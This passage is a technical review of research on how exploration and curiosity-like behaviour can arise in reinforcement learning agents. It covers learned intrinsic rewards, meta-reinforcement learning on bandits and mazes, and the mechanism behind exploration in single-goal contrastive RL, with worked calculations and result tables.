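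Averaged over training on the new task, agents with the reward found by the search succeeded in 46% of attempts, compared with 6% for agents with a standard novelty bonus and 0.4% for agents with only the task reward. But agents with a hand-designed reward that specified which key and door events mattered in that task succeeded in 77%. In the reward found by the search, only the need for new views returned after the agent had satisfied it, so the search did keep something like curiosity.

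Metoyer's analysis suggests that the other needs mattered more. Good rewards tended to give positive weights to picking things up and using doors, and these needs tended not to return. Metoyer estimates that about one in 16 randomly drawn rewards would get these choices right. That would explain why a reward picked from 120 random draws did about as well on the original two tasks as one from a more sophisticated search. Because so few choices were important, the designer had already determined much of the reward by selecting the four needs.

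The search also provided no protection against a shortcut that was unavailable while it ran. Metoyer added an action that instantly satisfied every need and trained new agents with the same reward on one of the original tasks. Average success fell from 83% to 14%, below the 29% achieved by agents with only the task reward, although the new agents collected nearly all the inner reward available.

Other researchers have language models write the reward functions. *R^2E* (2026) names L2R and Text2Reward as early systems of this kind and identifies Eureka as a landmark among those that improve rewards by evolutionary search. In Eureka, a model writes a reward as program code, agents train on it, and the model revises the code based on the results. *EvoNav* (2026) applies this approach to robot navigation, starting from a human template with a bonus for reaching the goal and a penalty for collisions.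 *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) starts with only the raw state of the simulator and a measure of success. But the language model has still learned from human writing, which probably includes many published reward functions, so if such a search arrived at a curiosity bonus, the model might have reproduced it from its training data. *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts with existing curiosity bonuses and searches for how their weight should change during training.

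### A learned reward with no novelty feature

In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) used a recurrent neural network as the reward function, without supplying a measure of novelty. The network carries a memory from one step to the next. It takes the agent's whole history of observations, actions and task rewards as input and outputs a single number, the inner reward. Its parameters start out random, so this number is meaningless at first.

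Each lifetime begins with a new task and an agent that acts at random. The agent learns from the inner reward alone. The training algorithm calculates how a small change to the reward network would have altered the agent's learning, and therefore its task reward over the rest of its life. It then adjusts the network to increase that task reward. Following these effects through thousands of learning steps is infeasible, so the algorithm follows them for a few steps and uses a second network to estimate the rest. Only the reward network carries over to the next lifetime.

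In one experiment, an invisible goal stayed in the same place for a lifetime of 200 episodes and moved between lifetimes. The learned reward came to favour places the agent had not visited. Once the agent found the goal, the reward led it straight back there every time. Agents with ICM or a bonus for rarely visited places kept exploring after finding it. New agents learned faster with the learned reward than with the bonus for rarely visited places.

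Another experiment shows more precisely which behavior the learned reward encouraged. In each lifetime, object A was worth something between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. An agent that lives for only one episode should choose C, which is worth 0.25 on average, against 0 for A. An agent that lives for many episodes should try both A and C, because the better of the two is worth about 0.40 on average. B's value is also uncertain, but it can never be higher than C's. Agents with the learned reward visited A and C in the first two episodes and then went to whichever was better, and the reward discouraged them from ever visiting B.

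So the network rewarded the agent for resolving an uncertainty only when the answer could be useful. Within a lifetime, the agent explores new places as an end in itself, because it has no other reward. But the network stops rewarding exploration where it is no longer useful, so the agent doesn't value learning in general. An agent trained this way would probably leave the useless box closed if earlier lifetimes had contained enough boxes like it.

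Among these searches, this is the best evidence that a curiosity drive can emerge without anyone specifying it. The researchers still chose tasks in which exploration is useful, gave the network the full history and scored it on whole lifetimes. When they gave the network only the current step, performance dropped sharply. When they scored it on single episodes, it did worse on the tasks with objects, because trying a bad object lowers the reward for that episode even if the knowledge helps later. All the tasks were small grid worlds.

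These tasks also didn't require an inner reward. Zheng and colleagues trained a policy with memory directly on task reward, across many lifetimes, and it did better than agents that started from scratch with the learned reward. But the policy did poorly when the researchers swapped left with right and up with down. New agents could still learn from the learned reward after the swap, and so could agents that could move diagonally or used a different learning algorithm, because the reward depends on where an agent ends up rather than on which action took it there.

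## Exploration learned from task reward alone

An agent may not need an inner reward to explore. The policy that Zheng and colleagues trained directly on task reward had no curiosity drive, so if it explored, it was because exploring had led to more reward during training.

### When trying the unknown arm is worth the cost

The gambler from the earlier example has a left machine that pays on 60% of pulls and a right machine that is equally likely to have any payout rate. Trying the right machine for the first time costs 0.1 coins on average, and what the gambler learns from it is worth more when more pulls remain.

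If the right machine has paid on w of its k pulls so far, the best estimate of its payout rate is (w + 1)/(k + 2). The estimate starts at 1/2, rises to 2/3 after one win and 3/4 after two, and falls to 1/3 after one loss. A win followed by a loss brings it back to 1/2. If the first try loses, the gambler does best to return to the left machine for good, so only a win makes the information useful:

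- **Two pulls.** After a win, the last pull is worth 0.667 coins on the right machine and 0.6 on the left. A win happens half the time, so the information is worth half of 0.067, or 0.033.
- **Three pulls.** After a win, the next pull on the right earns 0.667. If it wins too, the last pull is worth 0.75. If it loses, the gambler goes back to the left machine for 0.6. The two pulls are worth 0.667 + ⅔ × 0.75 + ⅓ × 0.6 = 1.367, against 1.2 on the left. Half the difference is 0.083.
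- **Four pulls.** After a win, the next pull again earns 0.667. A second win makes the last two pulls worth 1.5, and a loss sends the gambler back to the left machine for 1.2. The three pulls are worth 0.667 + ⅔ × 1.5 + ⅓ × 1.2 = 2.067, against 1.8 on the left. Half the difference is 0.133, which is more than the cost of 0.1.

| Pulls | Left machine only | Right machine first | Value of the information | Cost of the try |
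|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.133 | 0.033 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.783 | 0.083 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.433 | 0.133 | 0.1 |

With four pulls, the gain depends on the gambler being ready to change course twice. A gambler who stuck with the right-hand machine after one win, whatever happened next, would average exactly 2.4 coins, no more than a gambler who never tried it.

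For larger problems, exact formulas exist in only a few special cases, but training can find an approximation (Binz and Schulz, 2022, *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning*).

### Training across many tasks

Two groups published the same training method in 2016. Jane Wang and colleagues described it in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), and Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, gave it the name that stuck. It is the standard example of meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL):

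1. The training program draws a new task at random, such as a bandit (a set of slot machines, or "arms") with new payout rates.
2. The agent, a neural network with a memory, plays the task for several episodes. At every step it receives its last action and the resulting reward along with the new observation. Its memory carries over from one episode to the next.
3. The program clears the memory and draws another task. An ordinary RL algorithm adjusts the network's weights to raise the total reward over all the episodes of a task.

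The weights change slowly over thousands of tasks and stay fixed within each one, so the agent has to hold whatever it learns about a task in its memory. RL² is named for one RL algorithm producing another. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, points out that the need to explore is implicit in the objective, which is to maximize reward summed across episodes. The designer chooses that objective and supplies the memory and the range of tasks.

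Duan and colleagues compared their agent with several hand-designed bandit strategies. One was an approximation of the Gittins index, which is the best possible strategy for an endless game with discounted rewards. Another was Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933. It draws a random guess at each arm's payout rate from the player's current beliefs and picks the arm with the highest guess. At the gambler's machines, the guess for the right machine exceeds 0.6 on 40% of first pulls, so a Thompson sampler tries it 40% of the time. That rises to 64% after one win there, or falls to 16% after one loss. The method doesn't look ahead, so it would still try an untried right machine 40% of the time with only one pull left, when doing so is a mistake.

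The "greedy" strategy adds one imaginary win and one imaginary loss to each arm's results so far, then picks the arm with the best average. The table gives average total reward.

| Bandit | Random | Greedy | Thompson sampling | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 arms, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 5 arms, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 74.8 | 74.7 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 402.8 | 427.2 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

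RL² matched the best strategies in short games but did worse than they did in the longest one. When Duan and colleagues trained the same network to imitate the Gittins index, it did as well as the index. The network could therefore represent a better strategy than RL had found.

The greedy strategy also does well, even though it never gives up expected reward to gain information. With 5 arms, it earns as much as Thompson sampling over 100 pulls and more over 10 pulls. When an arm loses on its first pull, its estimated chance of winning drops to 1/3, below the 1/2 estimated for an untried arm, so the greedy player switches. It therefore tries new arms without seeking information, though it may settle on a mediocre arm that happened to win early. A high score in a short bandit game is therefore weak evidence that an agent seeks information.

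Duan and colleagues also trained agents to find a target in small 3D mazes. Each maze stayed the same for two episodes, and the agents' successful routes averaged 52 steps in the first and 39 in the second. The agents had evidently learned to search and then use what they found, although they sometimes forgot where the target was and searched again.

### Rentschler and Roberts's three conditions

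Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, proposed that this kind of exploration depends on three conditions. Tasks must recur so old information stays useful, the agent must remember earlier episodes, and training must give an action credit for reward in later episodes. They tested this by weakening or removing each condition in turn.

The agent was Llama 3.2 3B, a language model with about 3 billion parameters. It read a record of recent actions, observations and rewards, and estimated the value of each possible action. It learned by Q-learning, with no bonus for exploring. In the bandit tasks, it chose among three arms. In Frozen Lake, it had to cross a small grid without falling into a hole. Reaching the goal in t steps earned a reward of 1/t. After each episode the task changed with probability 1/n, so a task lasted n episodes on average.

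The table gives total reward per task, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a player who already knows the task scores 1. Memory is measured in tokens, the units the model reads its record in.

| Condition | Bandits | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks last 30 episodes, memory of 1,024 tokens | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| Tasks last 10 episodes | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| Tasks last 3 episodes | 0.325 | 0.254 |
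| Tasks last 1 episode | 0.043 | −0.050 |
| Memory of 256 tokens | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| Memory of 128 tokens | 0.574 | 0.047 |
| Memory of 64 tokens | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| Memory of 32 tokens | −0.052 | – |
| No credit across episodes | about the same | 0.408 |

In bandit tasks of 30 episodes, Thompson sampling scored 0.614, less than the trained agent. Rentschler and Roberts conclude that recurring tasks and memory are necessary for exploration to emerge, and that assigning credit across episodes is necessary only in some settings. They suggest that designers should put less effort into exploration bonuses and more into agents that learn from their history. This fits the broader thesis of "Reward is Enough" that maximising reward can produce most of the abilities associated with intelligence.

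The scores near zero confirm that exploration doesn't increase reward without both recurring tasks and memory, but they don't show how the agent's choices changed. If the task changes after every episode, even a perfect explorer scores about 0, because nothing it learns is useful later. An agent that forgets everything can't benefit from exploring either. Rentschler and Roberts call total reward the best measure of exploration, but the greedy strategy's results give reason to doubt this.

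They also recorded where the agent went in one Frozen Lake grid over ten runs. In the first three episodes of each run, it spent 85% of its steps on the starting square and the one next to it, often fell into holes and never reached the goal. From the eighth episode on, it almost always avoided the holes and sometimes reached the goal. The agent learned from its mistakes, but these records don't show whether it went to unfamiliar squares because they were unfamiliar. In some runs it never found the goal, and in others it found the goal early by chance and stopped exploring.

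### Exploration without credit for later reward

Rentschler and Roberts did not expect the bandit agent to do well without credit across episodes. Without it, the network is trained only to predict each arm's immediate reward, and an agent that considers only its next pull should never give up reward for information.

They call their proposed explanation pseudo-Thompson sampling. A network trained this way would normally output an average reward for each arm. But a language model's outputs can vary erratically with small details of a long record, so its estimates might behave like random draws from the range of plausible rewards. Picking the highest estimate would then approximate Thompson sampling, without anyone having programmed it. As evidence, they ran the agent many times on the same arms, each time after a different stretch of random play. Its choices varied a lot between runs at first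 and became more uniform as it gained experience.

Rentschler and Roberts acknowledge that theory does not yet support this mechanism. The evidence also fits a simpler explanation, that the agent was greedy and its choices varied only because of how each run began. If the random play used the same arms, each run began with different evidence, which alone would lead a greedy agent to different choices. If it used other arms, the agent began each run with three arms that looked equally good, and any irrelevant detail could have decided its choice. In both cases the choices would converge as evidence accumulated. Duan and colleagues' greedy strategy matched Thompson sampling in short games despite having no foresight, but Rentschler and Roberts did not compare their agent with a purely greedy one.

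A stricter test would keep the evidence the same and check whether the agent's choices match its uncertainty. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) ran tests of this kind on related models, which had learned by imitating good choices rather than by Q-learning. One test sorted the record of past pulls by reward, without changing any arm's number of pulls or total reward. Sorting would not change a Thompson sampler's probability of picking each arm, but it changed the models' probabilities. One model failed even though it earned almost as much reward as Thompson sampling in some bandits, so a similar score does not show that a model works the same way. The tests used 5,000 records each and could detect small deviations, so the models may still approximate Thompson sampling.

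Even true Thompson sampling would explain only some kinds of exploration. *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) points out that it guesses what the task is and then acts as if the guess were right. It therefore never takes an action whose only use is to provide information. In the active-inference maze with a cue in a side branch, a Thompson sampler would pick an arm and go there without looking at the cue. This may partly explain why the Frozen Lake agent did worse without credit across episodes. Rentschler and Roberts themselves suggest that the network cannot represent the range of possible rewards well enough over many steps.

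### Exploration supplied by random play

Rentschler and Roberts supplied exploration through the training data, which came entirely from agents that chose their actions uniformly at random, though they did not add an exploration bonus. Q-learning can work out the value of a good strategy from records of a bad one, so the model could learn what each choice leads to without exploring for itself.

The researchers also filled the agent's memory with random play before every test. If that play came from the task being tested, some of the exploring had already been done. If it came from an earlier task, the agent still started with an example of trying many different actions. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to use varied experience without a bonus, but it is weaker evidence that the model would have collected such experience by itself.

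Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *Agentic In-Context Learning*, avoided two of these weaknesses by training agents on their own interactions and examining their choices directly. An agent had to identify a hidden target and could use tools that gave noisy clues. It received a reward for a correct answer, minus a penalty for each tool use. The task was small enough to calculate the best choice in every situation. Wu and colleagues compared the trained agents with different strategies in situations where those strategies would make different choices.

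Agents rewarded only for the final answer came closest to full planning, which takes into account how one clue can make later clues more useful. Agents rewarded at each step for immediate progress towards an answer came closest to a short-sighted strategy, which judges a clue only by how much it would improve an answer given right away. When Wu and colleagues raised the discount factor, giving each action more credit for later progress, the agents moved towards full planning, with the switch coming between 0.5 and 0.7. A small language model showed the same contrast between final and step-by-step rewards.

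Compared with the bandit scores, this is better evidence that task reward alone can teach an agent to seek information. A hand-built reward for immediate progress made the agents less far-sighted. However, the agents received each tool's costs and error rates at the start, so they did not have to find out how the tools worked.

### How training can suppress exploration

An agent that trains on its own experience runs into what Liu and colleagues call a chicken-and-egg problem. In their example, a robot chef in an unfamiliar kitchen earns no reward for finding the ingredients until it can cook with them, and it can't learn to cook until it can find them. If it searches well but cooks badly, the low reward also trains it to search less. It then has fewer ingredients to cook with, so its cooking doesn't improve either.

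This can easily happen in the gambler's problem. With four pulls, trying the right machine costs 0.1 coins and brings in 0.133 if the gambler plays perfectly afterwards. A learner that sometimes ignores the result and goes straight back to the left machine gains from exploring only if it uses the result correctly more than 75% of the time (0.1 ÷ 0.133). A beginner won't, so early training teaches it to avoid the right machine, and it stops getting the practice it needs to improve.

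Liu and colleagues' method, DREAM, trains the two skills separately. During training, each kitchen has a label. One part of the agent learns to cook from the label alone, for instance by memorising where the ingredients are in kitchen 17, and a penalty discourages it from keeping information it doesn't need. Another part learns to explore, and is rewarded according to how much of the needed information it finds. In a new kitchen, which has no label, the agent explores for one episode and then cooks. DREAM earned 90% more reward than the best earlier methods on a set of difficult exploration tasks. But its designers had to add a reward for information, although the task determines which information earns it.

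*First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023) studied tasks in which exploring first means giving up reward. In its bandit task, one arm always gives a reward of 0.5 and the others give 0 on average, although some give far more. Over 100 pulls, four of five RL² agents learned to pull only the safe arm and scored exactly 50. When Norman and Clune lowered the safe arm's reward to 0, so that exploring no longer meant giving up reward, RL² did well.

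In another of their tasks, Dark Treasure Rooms, an agent moves through a grid without seeing what the squares contain. Each hidden item is worth between −4 and 2 and reappears in every episode. An unknown item is worth −1 on average, but one in three has a positive value, averaging 1 per visit. The agent therefore has to return to the good items in more than three later episodes to make up for what it lost while searching. In Ray Maze, the agent sees possible rewards from a distance but can't tell whether they are good or bad, and 70% of them are bad.

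The table compares average total reward for RL² and three other methods. VariBAD gives the agent an explicit estimate of which task it faces. HyperX adds a novelty bonus that fades to zero during training. First-Explore is Norman and Clune's own method.

| Task | RL² | VariBAD | HyperX | First-Explore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit with a safe arm | 56.1 | – | – | 127.7 |
| Dark Treasure Rooms | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 2.0 |
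| Ray Maze | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.47 |

In Ray Maze, the RL² and VariBAD agents learned to spin in place. HyperX's novelty bonus helped little, because the task reward kept discouraging exploration while the bonus faded.

First-Explore trains one policy to explore and another to exploit. The exploring policy gets credit when the exploiting policy then scores higher than before. Its own losses don't count against it, so a penalty would not stop it from doing something dangerous. After training, the program tests how many episodes of exploring work best before switching to the exploiting policy. Norman and Clune hope that such agents, trained on a suitable series of tasks, could develop "an analogue of curiosity", but they haven't shown this. Their method again depends on a designer to separate exploration from exploitation and give exploration its own training signal.

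Researchers have also returned to adding an exploration bonus when task rewards are rare. *MetaCURE* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) rewards an exploration policy for gaining information about which task it faces. The bonus is calculated by comparing the errors of two predictors, one that knows the task and one that has only the agent's history. Both predictors do equally badly on pure noise, so the agent earns no bonus for watching it.

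In *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying*, Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026) encouraged exploration without a bonus or a set of related tasks by scoring a policy on the best of several tries instead of the average. For example, if there is a 75% chance that only arm A gives a reward and a 25% chance that only arm B does, an agent with one try should always choose A. With two tries under the same policy, choosing A twice is no better than choosing it once, and the best policy chooses A only 75% of the time. In the survival game Craftax, agents trained with this kind of objective earned 11.9% of the maximum reward, compared with 9.3% for ordinary PPO agents and 11.7% for PPO agents with a bonus for varied choices. Nishimori and colleagues say that the behaviour in their game experiments looked more like random variation than a planned search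 for information. The designer also chooses how many tries the objective counts.

### More memory, more exploration

In Frozen Lake, every cut in memory lowered the score of Rentschler and Roberts's agents. In the bandit tasks, 256 tokens of memory worked slightly better than 1,024, probably because a short game needs no more, but the score fell sharply at 32. If tight limits on computation made agents curious, the agents should have explored more with less memory.

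Binz and Schulz provide more direct evidence, because they limited the agent's size and analysed its choices. They trained RL² agents on two-armed bandits with ten pulls, and capped the number of bits needed to store each agent's weights. Agents with fewer than about 140 bits chose almost at random, with a slight preference for the arm that had given more reward. Above that size, agents' choices increasingly resembled Thompson sampling. From about 1,400 bits, they also began to favour the arm they knew less about.

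In another experiment, agents had seen one arm three times and the other once, and had either one or six choices left. They chose the less familiar arm more often with six choices left than with one, and this difference was greater in larger agents. Binz and Schulz found no such effect of size on random exploration. They were modelling human behaviour, and people show a similar pattern between the ages of 12 and 28.

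In Sorg and colleagues' experiments, limited planning made a reward for exploring useful, but the researchers had to provide that reward. Binz and Schulz's agent receives no such reward, and tighter limits leave it less able to work out when gathering information is worthwhile. However, Binz and Schulz compressed the agent's whole strategy rather than a model it uses to predict its world, so their results don't rule out that compressing such a model could encourage exploration.

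## Exploration from compact predictive representations

When Binz and Schulz limited the size of an agent's whole strategy, the agent explored less. Other work limits only the vectors (lists of numbers) that an agent uses for prediction. Given a single distant goal, this agent explores widely without a reward, a curiosity bonus or related tasks to practise on. This is probably the closest any experiment has come to producing exploration from compact prediction.

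Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) introduced the method, now known as single-goal contrastive RL, in *A Single Goal is All You Need*. (The Liu who worked on DREAM is a different person.) They had expected it to explore badly and could not explain why it didn't. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the explanation in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*.

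### One goal and no reward

The agent receives a description of a single goal state, such as the coordinates of a robot's hand and a block when the block is in the correct bin. Its objective is to make that state as likely as possible in its future, with nearer times counting for more. In a world with separate, countable states, this is the same as maximizing a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. So the agent has a task, but until it first reaches the goal, it gets no feedback on whether it is getting closer.

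The learning algorithm comes from Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. It repeats three steps:

1. The agent acts for one episode, and the program stores what happened.
2. A "critic" learns to predict which states follow from which actions. One network turns the current state s and action a into a vector φ(s,a) of 64 numbers. Another turns a possible future state s_f into a vector ψ(s_f) of the same length. The critic's score for the pair is the product φ(s,a)ᵀψ(s_f), which multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results. For vectors of a given length, it is highest when they point in the same direction.
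3. The policy learns to pick actions whose vectors score highly with a goal's vector. It practises on many goals, which the program takes from states the agent has already reached.

Earlier versions also gave the agent a range of easier goals while it collected data. Liu and colleagues changed only this, so the agent always aims for the one hard goal during data collection.

To train the critic, the program takes a stored state and action, picks a state s₁ that the agent reached later in the same episode, and mixes it with states from other moments. The critic has to identify s₁ among the N candidates. Training maximises

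log [ exp(φ(s,a)ᵀψ(s₁)) / Σⱼ exp(φ(s,a)ᵀψ(sⱼ)) ]

where the sum runs over all N candidates. A small penalty also keeps that sum from straying far from 1.

The fraction is the probability that the critic assigns to the true future. Its negative base-2 logarithm is a code length, the number of bits needed to pick out the true future using the critic's predictions. If the critic scores four candidates equally, the code length is 2 bits. If it gives the true one a score of 2 and the others 0, the probability rises to 71% and the code length drops to 0.49 bits. The critic is a compressor in this sense, though it only has to tell futures apart and doesn't have to reproduce them in detail.

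After enough training, the score measures how much more likely the agent is to reach a state after this action than it is in general. The policy then maximises

φ(s,a)ᵀψ(g) + α × H

Here g is the goal, H is the entropy of the policy's choices (higher when the agent varies its actions more), and α is the weight on H.

There are two reasons to expect this to fail. The critic's examples don't include the goal until the agent first reaches it, so the critic's score for the goal looks meaningless before then. The algorithm also doesn't measure whether a place is new.

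### Results on three robot tasks and a maze

Liu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm and in a spiral maze. To see how hard the tasks were, they also let an agent act at random, and it never succeeded.

| Task | Episodes of random play without a success | Episodes before the method's first success (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Put a lid on a box | 600,000 | 3,197 |
| Move a block to another bin | 600,000 | 9,329 |
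| Put a peg into a hole | 600,000 | 15,895 |
| Get through a spiral maze | 400,000 | 11,724 |

Long before the first success, the robot learned to move its hand to different places, then to nudge and slide the object, and then to pick it up. It also did things with no direct connection to the goal, such as punching the lid so that it flipped over and pushing the block far away in arbitrary directions. Separate training runs ended with different solutions to the block task. In one, the robot slid the block against the wall of the bin and flicked it across, and in another it lifted the block and put it down gently.

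An agent trained with the same algorithm on a human-made set of goals, from easy to hard, did considerably worse on all four tasks. In the conference version of the paper, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2025) added a test with an easy goal near the start of the maze. The two agents did about equally well on it, so the advantage seems to depend on the goal being hard to reach. Soft actor-critic, a standard RL algorithm, rarely reached the goals even with a hand-written reward for partial progress. These comparisons did not include curiosity bonuses such as ICM or RND, so they don't show whether agents with those bonuses would have explored better or worse.

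Another experiment suggested that the benefit of aiming at one hard goal depended on the two vectors. When the researchers replaced the vectors with a single network that took in the state, action and goal together, the single-goal agent did worse than the agent with many goals. The researchers had to use smaller batches of data for both agents in this test.

### Resemblance to the goal as an implicit reward

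Bastankhah and colleagues explain the exploration using what they call ψ-similarity, the dot product ψ(s)ᵀψ(g) of a state's vector and the goal's. They scale all vectors to length 1, so the similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. It measures how much a state resembles the goal in the agent's current representation, which may have little to do with how close the state actually is to the goal.

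Their first theorem assumes that training makes an action's vector equal to the average vector of the states that follow it. The critic's score for the goal is then the average resemblance of those states to the goal:

φ(s,a)ᵀψ(g) = E[ψ(s_f)]ᵀψ(g) = E[ψ(s_f)ᵀψ(g)]

Suppose that going left leads equally often to states whose resemblance to the goal is 0.9 and 0.5, and going right to states where it is 0.5 and 0.3. The scores are the averages, 0.7 and 0.4, so the agent tends to go left, even if it has never seen the goal. In effect, it maximises a reward of ψ(s)ᵀψ(g) in every state it visits. Mohamed and colleagues trained similar vectors and then defined a bonus based on them, whereas here the reward follows from the score that the policy already maximises.

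The assumption is exactly true when the agent's stored trajectories have no states in common. It also holds up to a constant factor, which doesn't affect the choice of action, when the vectors are spread evenly in all directions. Most exploration happens early in training, when the vectors are still bunched together, and support for the theorem at that stage comes from experiments.

### Why visited places lose the resemblance

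An agent that seeks places resembling the goal would get stuck at the first one it found if the resemblance didn't fade. The second theorem explains why it fades.

At the start, every state's vector is close to the goal's. We can split each one into a part that points along the goal's vector, which all the states share, and a part of its own. The critic is trained to tell the true future from the other candidates. The shared part does not help with this, because it adds the same amount to every candidate's score and so cancels out of the fraction. A training step therefore leaves the shared part unchanged and lengthens the part that distinguishes one state from another. The program then scales the vector back to length 1, which shrinks the shared part.

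Suppose a vector has a shared part of 0.8 and an individual part of 0.6, so its length is 1. If a training step lengthens the individual part by 10%, to 0.66, the vector's length becomes 1.037. Scaling the vector back to length 1 leaves a shared part of 0.77 and an individual part of 0.64. After ten such steps the shared part is 0.46, and after thirty it is 0.08.

According to the theorem, the resemblance of all visited states to the goal eventually falls to zero if the agent has not visited the goal, the goal's vector stays fixed, the batches are large and the training steps are small. Training does not include unvisited states, so they keep their resemblance and become the most attractive. The agent then visits them, training removes their resemblance too, and the agent moves on.

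This comes close to what the case for emergence needs. The agent gets no reward for novelty, and it prefers unvisited places because a predictor with limited capacity drops what does not help it predict. But whether compression leads to exploration also depends on the value of the shared part before training. The theorem allows it to start out negative, so that every state's vector points away from the goal's. Training would shrink that part to zero as well, which would make visited states look more like the goal than unvisited ones. An agent with the same loss and the same limit on its vectors would then prefer the places it already knew.

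The argument depends on fixing the length of the vectors, not the number of entries in them. A vector that could grow freely would not have to give anything up. The proof assumes that there are very many entries, so that unrelated vectors are almost at right angles. Liu and colleagues did not fix the length of their vectors in the original algorithm, so the proof does not cover it. Their penalty on the sum of the scores may have a similar effect, because a part that all vectors share raises every score.

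### Experiments on the mechanism

To find out whether the behaviour depends on neural networks, Bastankhah and colleagues built a much simpler version that stores a separate vector of 16 numbers for each state. The program gives the agent the state that each action leads to. They tested it on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

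Before the agent solved the puzzle, the number of visits to a state became negatively correlated with the state's resemblance to the goal, as the theory predicts. The correlation became positive after the agent solved the puzzle, because the goal now appeared among the true futures in the critic's examples. Training therefore pulled the vectors of states on the way to the goal towards the goal's vector, and the agent could then follow those states back to the goal.

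In a four-room maze, the same simple agent had an imaginary goal, a random vector that did not represent any state. The vectors for the states in each room stopped resembling the goal vector in the order the agent reached the rooms, from the first to the farthest.

The strongest evidence comes from experiments on the full version, with networks, in which the researchers changed either the vectors or the agent's starting point:

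- They gave a patch of one room the goal's own vector. The agent visited that room much more often, and even in episodes where it reached the real goal, it frequently made a detour through the patch.
- They gave every state in one room the opposite of the goal's vector. The agent avoided the room both during and after training, and found other ways to the goal.
- They moved the agent's starting point closer to the goal partway through training. It went to the nearest region that resembled the goal, even when a shorter path led straight to the goal itself.

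These results are hard to explain unless resemblance to the goal guides the agent. The evidence for the robot arm is only observational. In the block task, the hand moved towards regions that resembled the goal, then went elsewhere after they stopped resembling it.

### A lookup table in place of the vectors

Bastankhah and colleagues also replaced the vectors in the simple version with a table of one number for every pair of states, trained with the same loss. This agent needed about 100 times as many samples to find the goal, and its success rate stayed low afterwards. They conclude that the exploration comes from learning compact ("low-rank") vectors, and that neither neural networks nor the contrastive loss alone can account for it.

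The difference arises because each number in the table changes only when its own pair of states comes up in training. No pair that includes the goal can come up until the agent has found the goal, so until then the agent learns nothing about where to look and must wander more or less at random. With vectors, learning to tell two visited states apart also changes how similar their vectors are to the goal's.

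So the vectors matter because every prediction about a state has to use the same few numbers. It is less clear whether their small size matters. The three-disk puzzle has 27 states, which take 432 numbers to store as vectors and 729 as a table, so the saving is not large. The five-disk puzzle has 243 states, which take 3,888 numbers as vectors and 59,049 as a table. Replacing the vectors with a table changes both the amount of storage and the sharing, so it can't isolate the effect of size. A direct test of the claim that tighter compression produces more exploration would vary the length of the vectors and measure how the agent's visits change.

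### Optimism and other things the designers supplied

The mechanism resembles optimism in the face of uncertainty, an approach in which optimistic starting estimates lead the agent to explore. R-MAX, an algorithm from 2002, initially assigns every state the highest possible reward and corrects these estimates as the agent visits states. It provably learns efficiently when the states can be listed.

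In single-goal contrastive RL, resemblance to the goal plays the role that assumed reward plays in R-MAX. Bastankhah and colleagues compared the two methods in a maze and found that both visited promising states until they reached the goal. The single-goal agent then switched quickly to exploiting what it had found, a pattern they liken to Thompson sampling. The resemblance value of a visited state falls gradually. With a neural network, the values of similar states nearby fall too, so the agent can rule out places without visiting every one.

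R-MAX was designed to be optimistic so that the agent would explore. Single-goal contrastive RL is harder to classify. In the simple version, the researchers built the optimism in by giving all states a common vector plus a little noise. In the full version, the optimism comes from the untrained network, which produces nearly the same vector for every state, including the goal. This is a by-product of how people build and initialise networks, and it is the best candidate in this work for something that arose by itself.

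In one experiment, two small patches of the four-room maze were given starting vectors at right angles to the imaginary goal's, while the rest of the maze was left as before. The agent was drawn to one new area after another but stayed away from the patches, although it knew as little about them as about other unvisited places. An agent that valued information would have had reason to explore the patches too, but this one goes to unfamiliar places only when their starting vectors happen to make them look promising.

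The designers also supplied the goal, in coordinates. A network that has learned to treat nearby coordinates alike can generalize from visited positions to those close by, which makes the search much easier. The robot agents also began with 10,000 steps of random actions.

The policy's objective includes an entropy term, α × H, which rewards a form of exploration and would disqualify the method under a strict definition of emergent exploration. The term rewards varied actions regardless of where they lead, and it is not enough to explain the results. Soft actor-critic has the same kind of term and rarely reached the goals, and the agent with the lookup table chose its actions with similar randomness but needed 100 times more samples. The comparisons don't show whether the method would explore as well without the term.

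### When the exploration stops

Exploration tapers off as the agent learns to reach the goal. Liu and colleagues divided the robot's workspace into small cells and counted how many the object had been in. The count rose steadily at first and levelled off as the robot began to succeed. It levelled off earlier for the lid and the peg, which the robot mastered sooner, than for the block. This happened without a schedule for reducing exploration. Once the agent has learned a path to the goal, other places no longer look as promising.

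In the simple version, an agent given an imaginary goal eventually covered the whole maze. By then every state's resemblance to the goal had fallen to zero, so the agent had no preference and wandered at random. When Liu and colleagues gave the full version an impossible goal in a maze, however, the agent seemed to head for the goal, got stuck, and left a fair number of places unexplored. Positions near the goal may have kept resembling it because a network gives similar vectors to similar coordinates.

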